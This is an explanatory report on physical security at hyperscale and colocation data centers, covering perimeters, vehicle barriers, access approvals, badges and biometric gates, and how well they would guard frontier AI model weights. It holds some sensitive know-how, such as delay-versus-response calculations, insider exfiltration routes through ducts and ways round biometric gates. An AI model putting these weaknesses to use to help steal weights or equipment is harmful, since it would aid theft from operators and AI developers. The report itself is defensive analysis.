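# Physical security at hyperscale and colocation data centers, and whether it is enough for frontier AI model weights

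## What data center security protects and how layers of defense work

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power, cooling and network equipment that keeps them running. Its physical security consists of the fences, guards, badges, cameras, locked doors and locked racks that control which people and vehicles get near those machines. The largest operators are the hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) that run very large data centers worldwide for their own services and for cloud customers. At the end of 2025 they had 1,360 large data centers and 48% of the world's data center capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026).

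These companies designed their security to protect the data of many ordinary customers. AI developers now use some of the same buildings to train and run frontier models, the most capable of their time. Security that is adequate for a retailer's sales records may not be enough for these models.

### Who controls the building

The servers stand in racks, which are tall metal frames, in large rooms called data halls. Much of the rest of the building serves these halls. AWS groups backup power, air conditioning and fire suppression equipment into an "infrastructure layer". All of it needs technicians, whose visits are themselves a security concern. *The data hall*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), prompts customers to check whether this equipment is outside the hall, so that fewer technicians need to go in.

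When a hyperscaler owns the building, it controls everything from the fence to the rack. If it leases an entire building instead, there are no other tenants inside, but the landlord may still run the power plant or employ the guards at the gate, depending on the contract.

In a colocation building, many firms rent space, power and cooling from one operator. A small tenant may have a few racks in a shared hall, perhaps inside a cage, a locked mesh enclosure around its equipment. A larger tenant may rent a private suite, which is a walled room or hall to itself. NPSA advises tenants with their own suite or hall to treat the edge of the area they control as their perimeter, because that is the first place they could detect an intruder coming for their data. The operator remains responsible for the fence and outer walls, and NPSA's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* lists questions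 for tenants to ask about them.

Hyperscalers also rent space in other companies' data centers. Google hosts some servers in third-party facilities, where it says it runs biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors independent of the operator's. According to DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026), about a third of the live capacity of ten leading hyperscalers was in colocation facilities at the end of 2025. The share was around 40% for Microsoft, 30% for AWS, 20% for Google and 12% for Meta, and close to 100% for Oracle and for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. Synergy Research Group, which covers the major cloud and internet firms more broadly, puts the leased share at a little over 40%. The colocation share will probably rise, since it makes up 44% of the capacity that hyperscalers are building or have committed to, according to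 DC Byte. However, DC Byte divides capacity only into owned and colocation, so its figures do not show how often a hyperscaler shares a building with other tenants.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers group what they protect under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), takes its definitions of these terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

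Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. The most obvious physical threat to it is that a technician could pull a drive from a rack and walk out with it. Encryption reduces this threat. Google, for example, encrypts user data before writing it to a drive, so a thief would also need the keys to read the data.

Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed the information. The threat here is that someone opens a server and attaches a small device or alters its built-in software. The server keeps working, and its owner may not notice the tampering.

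Availability means that people can reliably get the information when they need it. An intruder who cuts a power feed attacks availability without touching any data. Fires also threaten availability, and NPSA cites the March 2021 fire that destroyed a data center of the French cloud company OVHcloud. However, NPSA considers attacks meant to disrupt service less likely than attacks meant to acquire or degrade data.

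Measures that serve one of these aims can work against another, so a strong uptime record is poor evidence that a data center is protected against theft. Google keeps its services available with backup generators and by copying data to several sites, but each extra copy must also be guarded. Audits also cover more than one aim. Microsoft lists eight physical controls that outside auditors examine at its data centers, and two of them, critical environment maintenance and environmental controls, are for keeping the machines running.

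Theft of information also differs from theft of goods because nothing has to go missing. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, the NIST document that sets these terms for US agencies, defines a loss of confidentiality as unauthorized disclosure. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory check may not reveal the theft.

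### Model weights as a physical object

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. While the model is answering users, a full copy is held in the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that do its calculations. Other copies are kept on storage drives, including checkpoints, which are snapshots that developers save during training and later load to run the model.

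The research organization RAND (2024) estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that frontier models took up terabytes of storage. *Kimi K3*, the model card for an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or 5.6 at two bytes. The largest data center drives now on sale hold many times as much, so the whole model would fit on a single drive in a coat pocket.

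Google splits data into pieces and spreads them over many machines, so a drive pulled at random from such a system would probably hold only an encrypted fragment. Weights in accelerator memory, however, stay loaded for long periods, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how weights are laid out in that memory. An attacker with access to the hardware could therefore observe them repeatedly and piece partial captures together. *CloakLM* also notes that developers who rent accelerators control the software but not the physical machines. This means that the data center's guards often work for someone other than the owner of the weights. Neither of *CloakLM*'s points is based on a recorded theft.

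### Deter, detect, delay, respond

Layered defense puts a series of barriers, each with its own access check, between the public road and the asset. The most careful public accounts of how the layers work together come from nuclear security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handbook on protecting nuclear material and facilities describes deterrence and three functions that must work when deterrence fails.

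Deterrence succeeds when a potential intruder stays away after judging the chance of success too low or the personal risk too high. It is hard to measure, and the IAEA warns that operators should not take the absence of attacks as proof that their system deterred any.

Detection begins when a sensor trips, a guard notices something or an access check fails. It is complete only when a person has investigated the alarm and judged it genuine, so an alarm that an operator dismisses as wind does not count as detection. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), the US nuclear weapons laboratory that also designs protection for nuclear sites, summarizes this rule in its training slides as "no assessment = no detection".

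Delay is the time an intruder needs to get through the barriers, and it is shorter than most people suppose. Ross Anderson writes in the *Physical Protection* chapter of *Security Engineering* that a man with a sledgehammer can get through a cavity brick wall in under a minute. Certifiers rate a typical bank vault to resist attack for ten minutes, but a fire department with an abrasive wheel can open it in two. Reinforced concrete lasts longer, but eight inches of it will not stop people who can work undisturbed all weekend.

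Response is the arrival of enough suitably equipped guards or police to stop the intruders. If a single officer arrives in time but is outnumbered, the response may be recorded as prompt yet fail to stop them.

### Timely detection

These functions combine in one rule, which decides whether a set of barriers works:

**delay remaining after first detection > response time**

The *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) gives the condition for guards to arrive in time as T<sub>R</sub> > T<sub>G</sub>. Both times start at first detection. T<sub>R</sub> is how long the intruder needs to cross the remaining barriers, and T<sub>G</sub> is how long the guards need to check the alarm, pass on the call, collect equipment and get to the right place.

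In an example with invented numbers, a building has four barriers between the road and a rack. They delay an intruder by 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, or 300 seconds in total. A sensor trips when the intruder starts work on the barrier it covers. One guard force needs 240 seconds to arrive and another needs 420.

| First detection | Delay remaining | Response in 240 seconds | Response in 420 seconds |
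|---|---|---|---|
| At the outer barrier | 300 seconds | In time, with 60 seconds to spare | 120 seconds too late |
| Only at the last barrier | 120 seconds | 120 seconds too late | 300 seconds too late |

The building is the same in every cell, but the intruder fails in only one. Suppose the owner makes the first three barriers ten times stronger but leaves the only sensor on the last one. The intruder now needs 1,800 seconds to get through the first three instead of 180, but nobody responds during that time because nobody knows he is there. When the alarm sounds, he still needs 120 seconds to finish, and the response takes 240. The stronger barriers may deter some intruders, but they don't help the responders reach this one in time.

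The faster guards have enough time if the intruder is first detected at the second barrier, which leaves 270 seconds, but not at the third, which leaves 210. The second barrier is therefore their critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still helps. The slower guards have no such point anywhere on the route, so more sensors would not help them. The owner has to add delay after the first sensor or shorten the response. *Nuclear Security Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) separates three failures that make guards arrive too late: late detection, insufficient delay and slow response.

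Sensors sometimes miss intruders, so the IAEA expresses the rule as a probability. If the timely sensors detect an intruder with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance of interrupting the intruder is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…. Later sensors do not affect the result. Suppose only the sensors at the first two of four barriers are timely, and their detection probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. The chance of interruption is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.9. The IAEA multiplies this by the chance that the guards win the encounter. If that is 0.5, the system stops the intruder 45% of the time.

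The invented delays in the four-barrier example are roughly realistic. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of US military design criteria, gives sample delays of 8 to 10 seconds for climbing a fence, 1 to 2 minutes for an outer door, window or wall, and 2 to 4 minutes for a hardened inner door. It also allows 3 minutes for the intruder's work once inside, which the four-barrier example leaves out. A thief also has to get out, so Whitehead and colleagues have analysts trace a thief's path both in and out, but a saboteur's path only in. Defenders can rely less on this exit time when the target is information, because a thief who can send the data out from inside the building does not have to carry it past the guards.

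Intruders also choose their route. Whitehead and colleagues give the example of a hollow-core fire door in a wall of reinforced concrete two feet thick, where the wall adds no delay because an intruder can go through the door. Intruders can also rush the barriers to try to outrun the guards, or move slowly to try to avoid being noticed. The calculation has to hold for the worst combination of route and pace.

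The layered-defense model fits insiders poorly. A technician's valid badge opens the doors, so they barely delay him, and he can start at any point along the path. Stopping him depends almost entirely on someone noticing that he is doing something he isn't authorized to do.

### How strong the public evidence is

Outsiders seldom have the figures to check whether a data center's barriers would delay an intruder for longer than its guards take to respond. Sandia National Laboratories treats keeping design details out of the public domain as part of deterrence, and hyperscalers have the same reason to withhold them. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* describes an anti-climb fence, thermal cameras and round-the-clock patrols, but it doesn't give how long the fence would hold or how long the guards would take.

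That page is marketing, the weakest class of evidence. Such pages show what a company wants customers to believe about its sites in general. AWS's overview is even vaguer. It lists guards, fencing and intrusion detection as features that depend on the location, so a reader cannot tell which of these any one site has.

Technical documents are better sources because their claims are specific enough for a customer to check and later quote back to the company. Google wrote its infrastructure security overview, last updated in June 2024, for security executives, architects and auditors. In it, Google commits to the same controls in its own buildings and third-party ones unless it specifies otherwise, though this is still the company's own account.

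Public audit summaries and certificates show that an outside auditor examined certain controls, but usually not what the auditor did or found. Microsoft's page names its eight physical controls and dates the latest reports it lists to November 2024 and February 2025, but readers have to go to a portal for the reports themselves.

Full audit reports are stronger evidence because they describe the auditor's tests and any exceptions. Companies commonly release them only under a confidentiality agreement, so few outsiders can read them, and not all of those who can are allowed to quote them.

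Incidents are the strongest evidence about the defenses they tested, because the burglar or fire was real. But they are a skewed sample, since victims have reasons to keep quiet, failures make news more readily than foiled attempts, and successful covert copying of data may never be discovered.

Nuclear operators also learn how well their security works from force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack tests the guards. The IAEA calls performance testing the most important way to learn how effective a system is. Microsoft states that it regularly tests its data center security through internal and third-party audits, but its page doesn't give how long guards took to reach a test intruder, and neither do Google's and AWS's pages.

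## Fences, vehicle barriers and the guarded gate

Someone approaching a data center from the road usually passes signs first, then a fence, a vehicle barrier, cameras and patrols, a gate and open ground before reaching the outer wall. These layers offer the first chance to detect an intruder in time to respond.

The perimeter works better against force than against stealth. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) recommends that owners counter forcible attacks by deterring them, detecting them as early as possible, and delaying the attackers. For espionage, it puts less emphasis on delay, which helps only if guards know there is an intruder, and recommends placing barriers, access checks and detection as close to the asset as possible.

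### Signs and fences

Signs may deter casual trespassers and leave anyone found past them with less of an excuse, but they don't delay or detect anyone. Google counts signs and fencing as the first of its six layers. Amazon, by contrast, planned to put up no new sign beyond the street address at a data center in Warrenton, Virginia, according to the Town of Warrenton's *Staff Analysis* (2022). An unmarked building is harder to identify but gives up some deterrence. The Warrenton records are unusually detailed, but they describe a plan, and Amazon's right to build there is in dispute, as Amazon Data Services' *Statement of Justification in Support of Appeal* shows.

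A fence delays a fit intruder for only about ten seconds, according to the US military's sample figures. The colocation company Switch's own data center standard requires a fence at least 7 feet high, topped with three strands of barbed wire leaning outward at 45 degrees. Such a fence takes a little longer to climb, but no longer to cut through with bolt cutters. A fence alone also doesn't detect intruders. Equinix, another colocation company, fits detection devices to its fencing, which can let guards start responding before an intruder reaches the building.

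Local planning rules can limit fence height. On Guam, a data center developer needed permission for an 8-foot fence where the limit was 6 feet, according to Isla Public Media (2025). The City of Suwanee, in Georgia, allows only 4 feet in front yards, so the applicant for a 297,000-square-foot data center there had to ask for an exception. Amazon also asked for a fence height allowance at Warrenton, according to the Town of Warrenton's *Staff Report* (2023).

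### How crash ratings work

An ordinary fence will not stop a truck, but bollards, steel wedges, a reinforced fence, or a steep enough ditch or earth bank can. The usual US test for such barriers is F2656, the *Standard Test Method for Crash Testing of Vehicle Security Barriers* (2023), from the standards body ASTM International. A laboratory drives a vehicle at a right angle into the most vulnerable part of the barrier and measures how far the vehicle gets.

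The resulting rating has two parts. The first gives the vehicle and its speed. M stands for the standard test truck, which weighs 6,800 kg (15,000 pounds), so M30, M40 and M50 mean that truck at a nominal 30, 40 and 50 mph. The second part gives the penetration distance:

| Rating | How far the vehicle gets past the barrier's front edge |
|---|---|
| P1 | 1 meter or less |
| P2 | More than 1 meter, up to 7 meters |
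| P3 | More than 7 meters, up to 30 meters |

For trucks, ASTM measures to the front of the cargo bed, because that is where a bomb would probably be.

The energy that the barrier has to absorb is half the truck's mass times the square of its speed:

- **At 30 mph (13.4 m/s):** ½ × 6,800 × 13.4² ≈ 0.6 megajoules
- **At 50 mph (22.35 m/s):** ½ × 6,800 × 22.35² ≈ 1.7 megajoules

The faster truck has two-thirds more speed but nearly 2.8 times the energy. An owner who puts sharp bends in the approach road can therefore make do with a much weaker barrier. (ASTM's table gives matching energies in foot-pounds, but its kilojoule figures are ten times too small.)

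Vehicle weight matters as well. ASTM has a separate class for a loaded dump truck of 29,500 kg, which has about 2.7 megajoules of kinetic energy at 30 mph. An M50 rating therefore does not show that a barrier would stop such a truck, even at moderate speed.

A rating is also based on one test of one specimen, struck at one point and usually set in compacted gravel. ASTM warns that the same barrier may perform differently in other soil or when hit at another point. The barrier does not have to work after the impact to pass, so a rating does not show that it would stop a second vehicle.

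### Cameras, patrols and the gate

Cameras and sensors along the fence detect intruders but don't delay them. Conventional cameras also need light, which the owner may not fully control. Microsoft lights its exteriors 24 hours a day, but Amazon agreed to dim its lights in Warrenton by half between 11 p.m. and dawn, according to the town. Thermal cameras don't need light because they detect heat.

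Patrolling guards can notice things cameras miss, such as a cut in the fence behind a generator. But a guard is in only one place at a time, and an intruder can learn a regular round by watching it. The colocation company QTS (2024) specifies random armed patrols at the data centers it reserves for US government work. Guards may also spot someone preparing an attack. NPSA points out that attackers who expect only one chance will usually study a site first, and it offers training in recognizing people who do this.

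The gate is the one place where the vehicle barrier has to open many times a day. A second vehicle could follow an approved one through, so Google makes each gate close before the next driver can badge in (Wong, *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, 2020). QTS's government sites have both a badge-operated barrier and a guard who checks in every vehicle. QTS also screens mail for explosives in a separate facility. Amazon's Warrenton plan included a guard booth and a cargo screening building (Town of Warrenton, *SDP 2023-6 Warrenton Data Center*, 2023).

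Fences, barriers and gate checks don't stop a driver who has a valid badge and a genuine delivery but means harm. A careless or bribed guard can also let an attacker through. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* describes one precaution against this, which is to have supervisors watch both the gate officers and the visitors on camera.

### Open ground and the outer wall

Open ground adds little delay, since a person running at 5 meters per second crosses 50 meters in ten seconds. But it leaves an intruder without cover and keeps a vehicle bomb at a distance. That distance shrinks if a truck hits the barrier and its cargo travels past it. If a P3 barrier stands 40 meters from the building, the cargo may come to rest only 10 meters from the wall. With a P1 barrier in the same place, it would stop at least 39 meters away.

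Town rules can also conflict with keeping the ground clear. Warrenton's zoning ordinance calls for a double row of evergreens, or shrubs on a low bank, wherever a data center is visible from a park or faces homes. The plants make it harder to study the building from outside, but they can hide an intruder from the cameras.

The outer wall is the first barrier that is likely to delay an intruder for a minute or more. Switch requires windowless walls of concrete or a similar material, with reinforced doors in steel frames. Equinix's building in Dallas has concrete panels over a steel frame, according to the company's *DA9 Dallas IBX® Data Center* (2023). QTS reinforces the facades of its government buildings against blasts if they have three or more stories.

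Data centers need a lot of air and water, so their walls have more openings than a warehouse's. NPSA advises owners to put grilles over any vent, duct or wastewater pipe that a person could fit through. It also suggests mesh over smaller ducts, because an insider could pass something out through one and avoid the security checks. An insider could use such a duct to remove a single drive holding a model's weights.

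### What each company discloses

Google describes a crash barrier at its second security layer, along with the anti-climb fence, overlapping thermal cameras and constant patrols. Google Cloud also lists laser-based intrusion detection. ServeTheHome's *The 6 Layers of Google GCP Data Center Security*, based on a Google video, describes the barrier as designed to stop a fully loaded truck. It gives no weight or speed, so the truck could be the 6,800 kg test truck or one four times as heavy.

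Microsoft describes tall fences of steel and concrete around "every inch of the perimeter", a well-defined access point, bollards, and gates with cameras. In an older blog post, Microsoft wrote that such fences were "typically" there. The current page omits that word, and it isn't clear whether the sites changed or only the text. The claim without "typically" is also hard to apply to buildings that Microsoft leases, where the landlord may own the fence.

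**AWS** lists no vehicle barrier on its current page, and the features it does list vary by location. At a 2015 conference, Jerry Hunter, then its vice president of infrastructure, described an outer fence that was either crash-rated or backed by Jersey barriers, the concrete blocks used to divide highways. Darrow (2015), in *Think your data center is more secure than the cloud?*, reported the talk but gave no crash rating. The talk is eleven years old, so it is evidence only of what AWS did then.

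| Company | Vehicle barrier described | Crash rating published |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Crash barrier | None |
| Microsoft | Bollards "and other measures" | None |
| AWS | None on its current page | None |
| QTS, government-only sites | Anti-ram fence and gate barrier | K12, for the fence |
| Switch | None in its standard | None |
| Equinix, Dallas DA9 | None; "Authorized vehicles only" | None |

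QTS is the only one of the six companies to publish a crash rating, K12, and it does so only for sites closed to commercial customers. K12 is the US State Department's older label for a barrier that stops a 15,000-pound truck traveling at 50 mph. The label doesn't specify how far the truck may get past the barrier. The department's 1985 test allowed up to 15 meters at its loosest level, while the 2003 revision allowed only 1 meter. QTS doesn't give the edition or the distance.

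The other companies may well have rated barriers that they prefer not to discuss. Amazon Data Services' *SDP-2023-6 plan resubmission* (2023) asked Warrenton to withhold dozens of drawings from the public, partly because they showed the fence's route and materials. NPSA gives owners similar advice about planning documents, and recommends showing security details to prospective customers under a non-disclosure agreement. An AI developer negotiating for a building can therefore ask for the crash rating, even though the public can't check it.

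### Power, fiber, cooling and the sky

Much of the equipment that keeps a data center running is outside its thickest walls, and some of it is outside the fence. Warrenton's council barred Amazon from building a substation on the property, according to the Town of Warrenton's *Special Use Permit Conditions of Approval* (2023). Power would have to come through underground lines from an off-site substation that Amazon's guards would not control. By contrast, the QTS campus in Fort Worth has its own substation, according to a QTS data sheet (2024).

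Cooling equipment needs outside air, so it often stands on the roof or in a yard. AWS's *Warrenton Data Center Project* shows chillers on the roof. Amazon shows a water building separate from the four data center buildings at a campus it plans to lease in Frederick County, Maryland. In 2015, Hunter described a more protected layout, with chillers and switchboards behind a second wall that only their engineers could pass.

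Damage to one component can affect others. In 2007, a truck hit a transformer in Dallas, apparently by accident, and cut power to a data center. The site had a backup generator, but two chillers failed to restart and the operator had to take customers' servers offline, according to MSP Channel's *Why physical data centre security is as important now as ever*. QTS keeps 96 hours of generator fuel at Fort Worth but only 8 hours of stored cooling, so an attacker who wrecked the chillers would force a shutdown much sooner than one who cut the grid connection.

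Fiber cables run under public land before they reach the site. The UK's NPSA says the covers over cable chambers are often overlooked, and recommends locking and monitoring them. The usual protection against a cut is a second route. Switch requires at least two pathways into each facility, and AWS's *Infrastructure Layer* describes redundant telecommunications, power and water. *Data centre security* (2023), by NPSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests that owners check whether their communications routes are physically separate, since two cables in the same trench can fail together.

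Fences and bollards do not stop aircraft. Drones, which have already struck AWS sites, can fly over the perimeter and reach rooftop chillers. None of the six companies' perimeter descriptions includes a way to detect or stop drones.

These weaknesses mostly threaten availability, and a company with spare capacity elsewhere can move its services there. But a tap on a fiber cable could expose any traffic the company had not encrypted.

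### Building crews on a working campus

Data center companies often open a site in stages, so construction workers are inside the fence while servers are running. Warrenton's permit conditions would let Amazon start up one phase of the building before finishing the rest. AWS expected the project to create about 300 construction jobs and 25 to 30 direct jobs. Even if a third of the construction workers were on site at once, they would outnumber the permanent staff by at least three to one.

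Construction weakens detection more than delay, because a stranger carrying a power saw near the outer wall or a truck parked beside the generators looks normal. Crews can also do harm that lasts after they leave, by hiding a device in a wall or leaving a duct without its mesh. NPSA warns that design and construction mistakes can affect the finished building's security, and advises owners to share sensitive drawings only with people who need them.

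QTS hires US companies and US citizens for construction at its government sites, and has surveillance technicians watch and document the work. Google, Microsoft and AWS don't describe similar measures on their perimeter pages, or a separate fence or gate for construction crews, though they may have both. If crews come in through the main gate, the building's walls and doors, rather than the fence, have to keep them away from the working servers.

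## From access request to server floor: permissions, badges and biometric gates

Most people who reach a data center's server floor have the operator's permission to be there. An attacker who gets permission, or uses someone else's, doesn't need to climb a fence or break through a wall. The operator therefore has to choose carefully whom it approves, and check at each door that the person entering is the one it approved. The route of a technician sent to replace a faulty server shows how AWS, Microsoft and Google do this.

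### Requesting access

The technician needs approval before he arrives. Under AWS's *Data Center Controls*, he has to give a business reason, name the layer of the data center he needs to enter, and request access for a limited time. AWS says the reviewers include an "area access manager". AWS grants access to each layer separately, so an electrician with permission to service the generators in the infrastructure layer can't use it to enter a server room. When the approved time runs out, AWS revokes the permission, even if the technician still works for Amazon.

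This approach is called least privilege: people get only the access their work requires. Microsoft and Google follow it too. At Microsoft, a Datacenter Management team approves requests through a ticketing system and renews access only if the business need remains. Microsoft also has separate maintenance teams for servers and for power, cooling and other building systems, which should make it easier to keep people who never repair servers off the server floor.

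Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* requires two approvals for a badge, from the requestor's manager and from the data center's director. The addendum is part of Google's contract with its cloud customers, so they can hold Google to it, but that doesn't prove that every site complies. The second approval is useful only if the director checks the request independently.

AWS gives staff who work at a site every day standing permissions that match their jobs, so they don't have to justify each repair. An area access manager routinely reviews the staff lists. Employees without an ongoing need for access have to use the visitor process. AWS doesn't publish the longest period it will approve for "time-bound" access.

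Approval also differs from vetting, which examines the person rather than the task. Google promises in its contract to run "reasonably appropriate" background checks on its personnel, as far as local law allows. AWS restricts physical access to its GovCloud (US) data centers to employees whose US citizenship it has validated. Neither check is equivalent to a government security clearance.

### Getting to the server floor

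When the technician arrives, he has to prove who he is. Google requires everyone who enters to show proof of identity to the site's security staff, and Microsoft verifies identity before it issues or activates a badge. After that, the companies' published rules differ:

| Stage | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the floor | Two-factor authentication at least twice | Two-factor authentication with biometrics, repeated for highly sensitive areas | Badge reader at every access point; badge and biometrics in the corridor to the floor |
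| Against following someone in | Alarm if a person enters a server room without authenticating | Alarm if a door stays open too long | One-person "circle lock" at some layers; alarm if a door stays open too long |
| Leaving the floor | Badge needed to exit | Full-body metal detection, then a final checkpoint | Metal detectors and video surveillance |

Two-factor authentication combines two kinds of proof, such as a badge and a PIN, or a badge and an eye scan. A thief who steals only the badge can't get through. However, a PIN is much easier to share with a colleague than an eye scan. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* lists biometric authentication among the measures at the perimeter and building entrances, but doesn't specify that either of the two checks before the server floor must include it. If both checks used a badge and a PIN, anyone who borrowed them could pass both. The second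 check would still catch someone who had slipped through the first door behind another person.

An intruder can get past a badge reader without any technical skill by following someone else through the door, which is known as tailgating. One remedy is an access control vestibule, a small space between two interlocked doors that admits one checked person at a time. Google uses a version that it calls a circle lock. Wong, a Google employee who toured one of its data centers, describes swiping a badge and then stepping into a tubular doorway that allows only one person inside at a time, checks the badge again and scans the visitor's eyes.

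The AWS alarm, by contrast, reports a tailgater who has already passed the last door and entered the server room, so the guards must check the alarm and reach him before he finishes at the rack. Microsoft's system automatically shows live video of a door when its alarm goes off, and a supervisor is always in the control room. Google's on-site security staff monitor all of the site's alarms. AWS sends its server room alarms to Security Operations Centers around the world, which support the guards on site. This could add a step before anyone starts moving toward the door, though AWS may also alert the local guards directly.

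Some doors can be opened without a badge. Fire doors have to let people out in an emergency, so Google fits them with alarms, and AWS's server room doors sound an alarm when someone opens them for an emergency exit. Mechanical keys also open doors without an eye scan. Microsoft keeps its keys in an electronic system that a security officer opens with a badge and a PIN. It audits the keys daily and doesn't let anyone take them off the site. If one goes missing, Microsoft may change the lock on a single rack or door, or rekey the entire facility.

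### How biometric matching works

To use a biometric gate, the technician must first enroll. A camera photographs his irises, and software converts the images into a template, a numerical record of their patterns. Each time he comes to the gate, the system takes new images, makes a new template and calculates how similar it is to the stored one. The gate opens if the similarity score reaches a set threshold.

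The score varies from one visit to the next because the images vary. NIST, which runs a continuing evaluation of iris recognition software, finds that the software tends not to recognize people who were blinking, moving or looking away. The system therefore can't require an exact match the way a password check does.

In an example with invented scores out of 100, the technician scores 85 on a clear scan and 66 when he blinks. A stranger using his badge happens to have similar eyes and scores 70. (Most strangers would score far lower.) The result depends on the threshold:

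| Threshold | Technician, clear scan (85) | Technician, blinking (66) | Stranger with his badge (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Admitted | Admitted | Wrongly admitted |
| 68 | Admitted | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly admitted |
| 75 | Admitted | Wrongly rejected | Rejected |

Admitting the stranger is a false accept, and turning away the technician is a false reject. NIST's *IREX 10* explains that adjusting the system to reduce one error increases the other. No threshold in the example classifies all three people correctly. A data center will usually prefer a high threshold, since a technician who is rejected because of a blink can try again.

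Real systems can make both errors rare. *IREX IX Part One* (Quinn, Grother and Matey, 2018) tested 46 matching algorithms on about 700,000 iris images. The best algorithm wrongly rejected about 1 in 175 genuine comparisons when the threshold was set to accept 1 in 100,000 impostor comparisons. At a gate with those error rates and 500 legitimate entries a day, about three people would have to try again each day.

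These figures apply when the system compares a person with one stored template, which it can do if the badge identifies whose template to use. A gate that searched every template instead would give a stranger more chances to match someone. If each comparison had a false accept rate of 1 in 100,000 and the errors were independent, a stranger would have about a 1% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 enrolled people. Google's circle lock checks both badge and eyes, but Google doesn't specify whether it compares the eyes with one template or with all of them.

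The test is also limited as evidence of how well iris recognition works at a gate. Quinn and colleagues used stored images rather than live people, and they caution against applying the error rates to other cameras and conditions. Their impostors weren't trying to look like anyone else, whereas an attacker might show the camera a printed iris or wear a patterned contact lens. *NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (2025)* point out that biometrics aren't secrets, since a high-resolution camera can capture someone's iris pattern.

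The guidelines cover logging in to online services rather than opening doors, but a careful buyer might ask for similar standards. The guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. They recommend a false non-match rate below 5% and, in tests, accepting fewer than 7% of fakes. Under these limits, an attacker might do much better with a good fake than with his own eyes. The system must also stop accepting rapid retries after five failures in a row, or ten if it can detect fakes.

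NIST allows biometrics only alongside a physical token, such as a badge. A European specification for critical infrastructure also treats the biometric as a second factor, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric authentication for critical infrastructure access control*. It measures the rates of false accepts, false rejects and failed enrollments. AWS, Microsoft and Google don't give any of these rates in their accounts of data center access.

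They also don't explain what happens when the gate keeps rejecting an approved technician. A guard presumably checks his identity and lets him in another way. If so, an attacker with a convincing story might find it easier to fail the scan and persuade the guard than to fool the camera.

Anyone can carry a badge, but a biometric gate checks the person carrying it. A gate with a low false accept rate therefore makes a lost or borrowed badge much less useful. The match is still "inherently probabilistic", according to a UK guide to biometric doors covered in Biometric Update's *Guide published to aid biometric authentication in automatic access control deployment*, so the same guide overstates the case when it presents these doors as the only way to be certain that the enrolled person is there.

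### Visitors, vendors and repair contractors

The technician may work for another company, such as the server or chiller manufacturer. At AWS, an approved employee has to apply for third-party access for him, stating a reason, layer and time limit, as for an employee's request. Google requires temporary entrants to get advance approval from the data center's managers for the particular site and internal areas, then sign in and refer to an approved access record. Microsoft requires visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get approval from datacenter management before they arrive.

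An operator may not have vetted a one-time visitor, so it provides an escort instead. AWS staff sign visitors in and stay with them continually. Microsoft gives visitors badges marked "Escort Only", which don't open any doors. The escort is a full-time Microsoft employee or someone else approved by datacenter management, and control room staff also follow the visitor on camera.

How well an escort protects equipment depends on how closely they watch and how well they understand the work. An escort can easily see a visitor walk toward the wrong rack, but may not recognize that a specialist has connected the wrong cable or fitted an extra part. The companies' visitor rules neither require escorts to understand the work nor limit how many visitors each escort can supervise.

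Microsoft lets visitors bring personal phones and laptops into the server rooms, but only for emergency calls and taking notes. Visitors may not take photographs or plug a phone into a device. Enforcing these rules falls largely to the escort, because a metal detector can't show how a visitor will use a phone he is allowed to carry. Datacenter management must separately approve equipment for maintenance work, but a contractor's approved diagnostic laptop could still carry malicious software unless someone examines what is on it.

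Some contractors can get their own access instead of entering as visitors. Google lets authorized contractors request electronic badges, and AWS lets vendors who need to be on site apply for access. Once they have a badge and permission, contractors can go through the gates much as employees do. Their employers may have hired and vetted them, so the data center's security depends partly on those companies' standards.

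Customers usually have less access than contractors. AWS doesn't give them tours, because a tour would bring them physically close to other customers' equipment. The rule is sensible for a shared building, but it means that an AI developer renting AWS servers can't walk the technician's route to see whether the gates work as described.

### Leaving the floor

After the technician replaces the server, AWS requires him to badge out of the server room, and an alarm sounds if he leaves without doing so. The badge records show who is inside and for how long, but not what they are carrying. AWS doesn't mention metal detectors in its account of its server room controls.

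Microsoft screens everyone's full body for metal on entry and exit. Google Cloud uses metal detectors and video to help prevent equipment from leaving the floor without authorization. These checks should catch someone carrying out a standard server drive in a pocket. Such a drive could hold an entire model, but neither company publishes the size of the smallest object its detectors can find. The checks also can't detect data that a technician has copied onto a device he was allowed to bring in.

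Microsoft's visitors hand in their temporary badges at the final checkpoint, and staff remove the access levels before reusing the badges. If a visitor leaves with a self-expiring sticky badge, it expires within 24 hours. The technician's permission ends when its approved time runs out, or earlier if he leaves the company or changes jobs.

The records of his visit last longer, but not indefinitely. Microsoft keeps surveillance recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise. Google's contract allows a shorter period, up to 30 days depending on activity. Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* warns that organizations can take months or years to discover a breach. By then, the video of what the technician did could be gone, though the badge log might still place him there.

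### Every gate depends on the permission list

Badge readers and biometric gates check whether a person is on the list for that door and is who he claims to be, but they can't check whether he should be on the list. An attacker could get on it by taking a job as a technician and giving a believable reason for his visit. At a gate with the error rates that Quinn and colleagues measured, he would, once approved, get through on his first attempt more than 99% of the time, while a stranger with a stolen badge would get through about once in 100,000 attempts.

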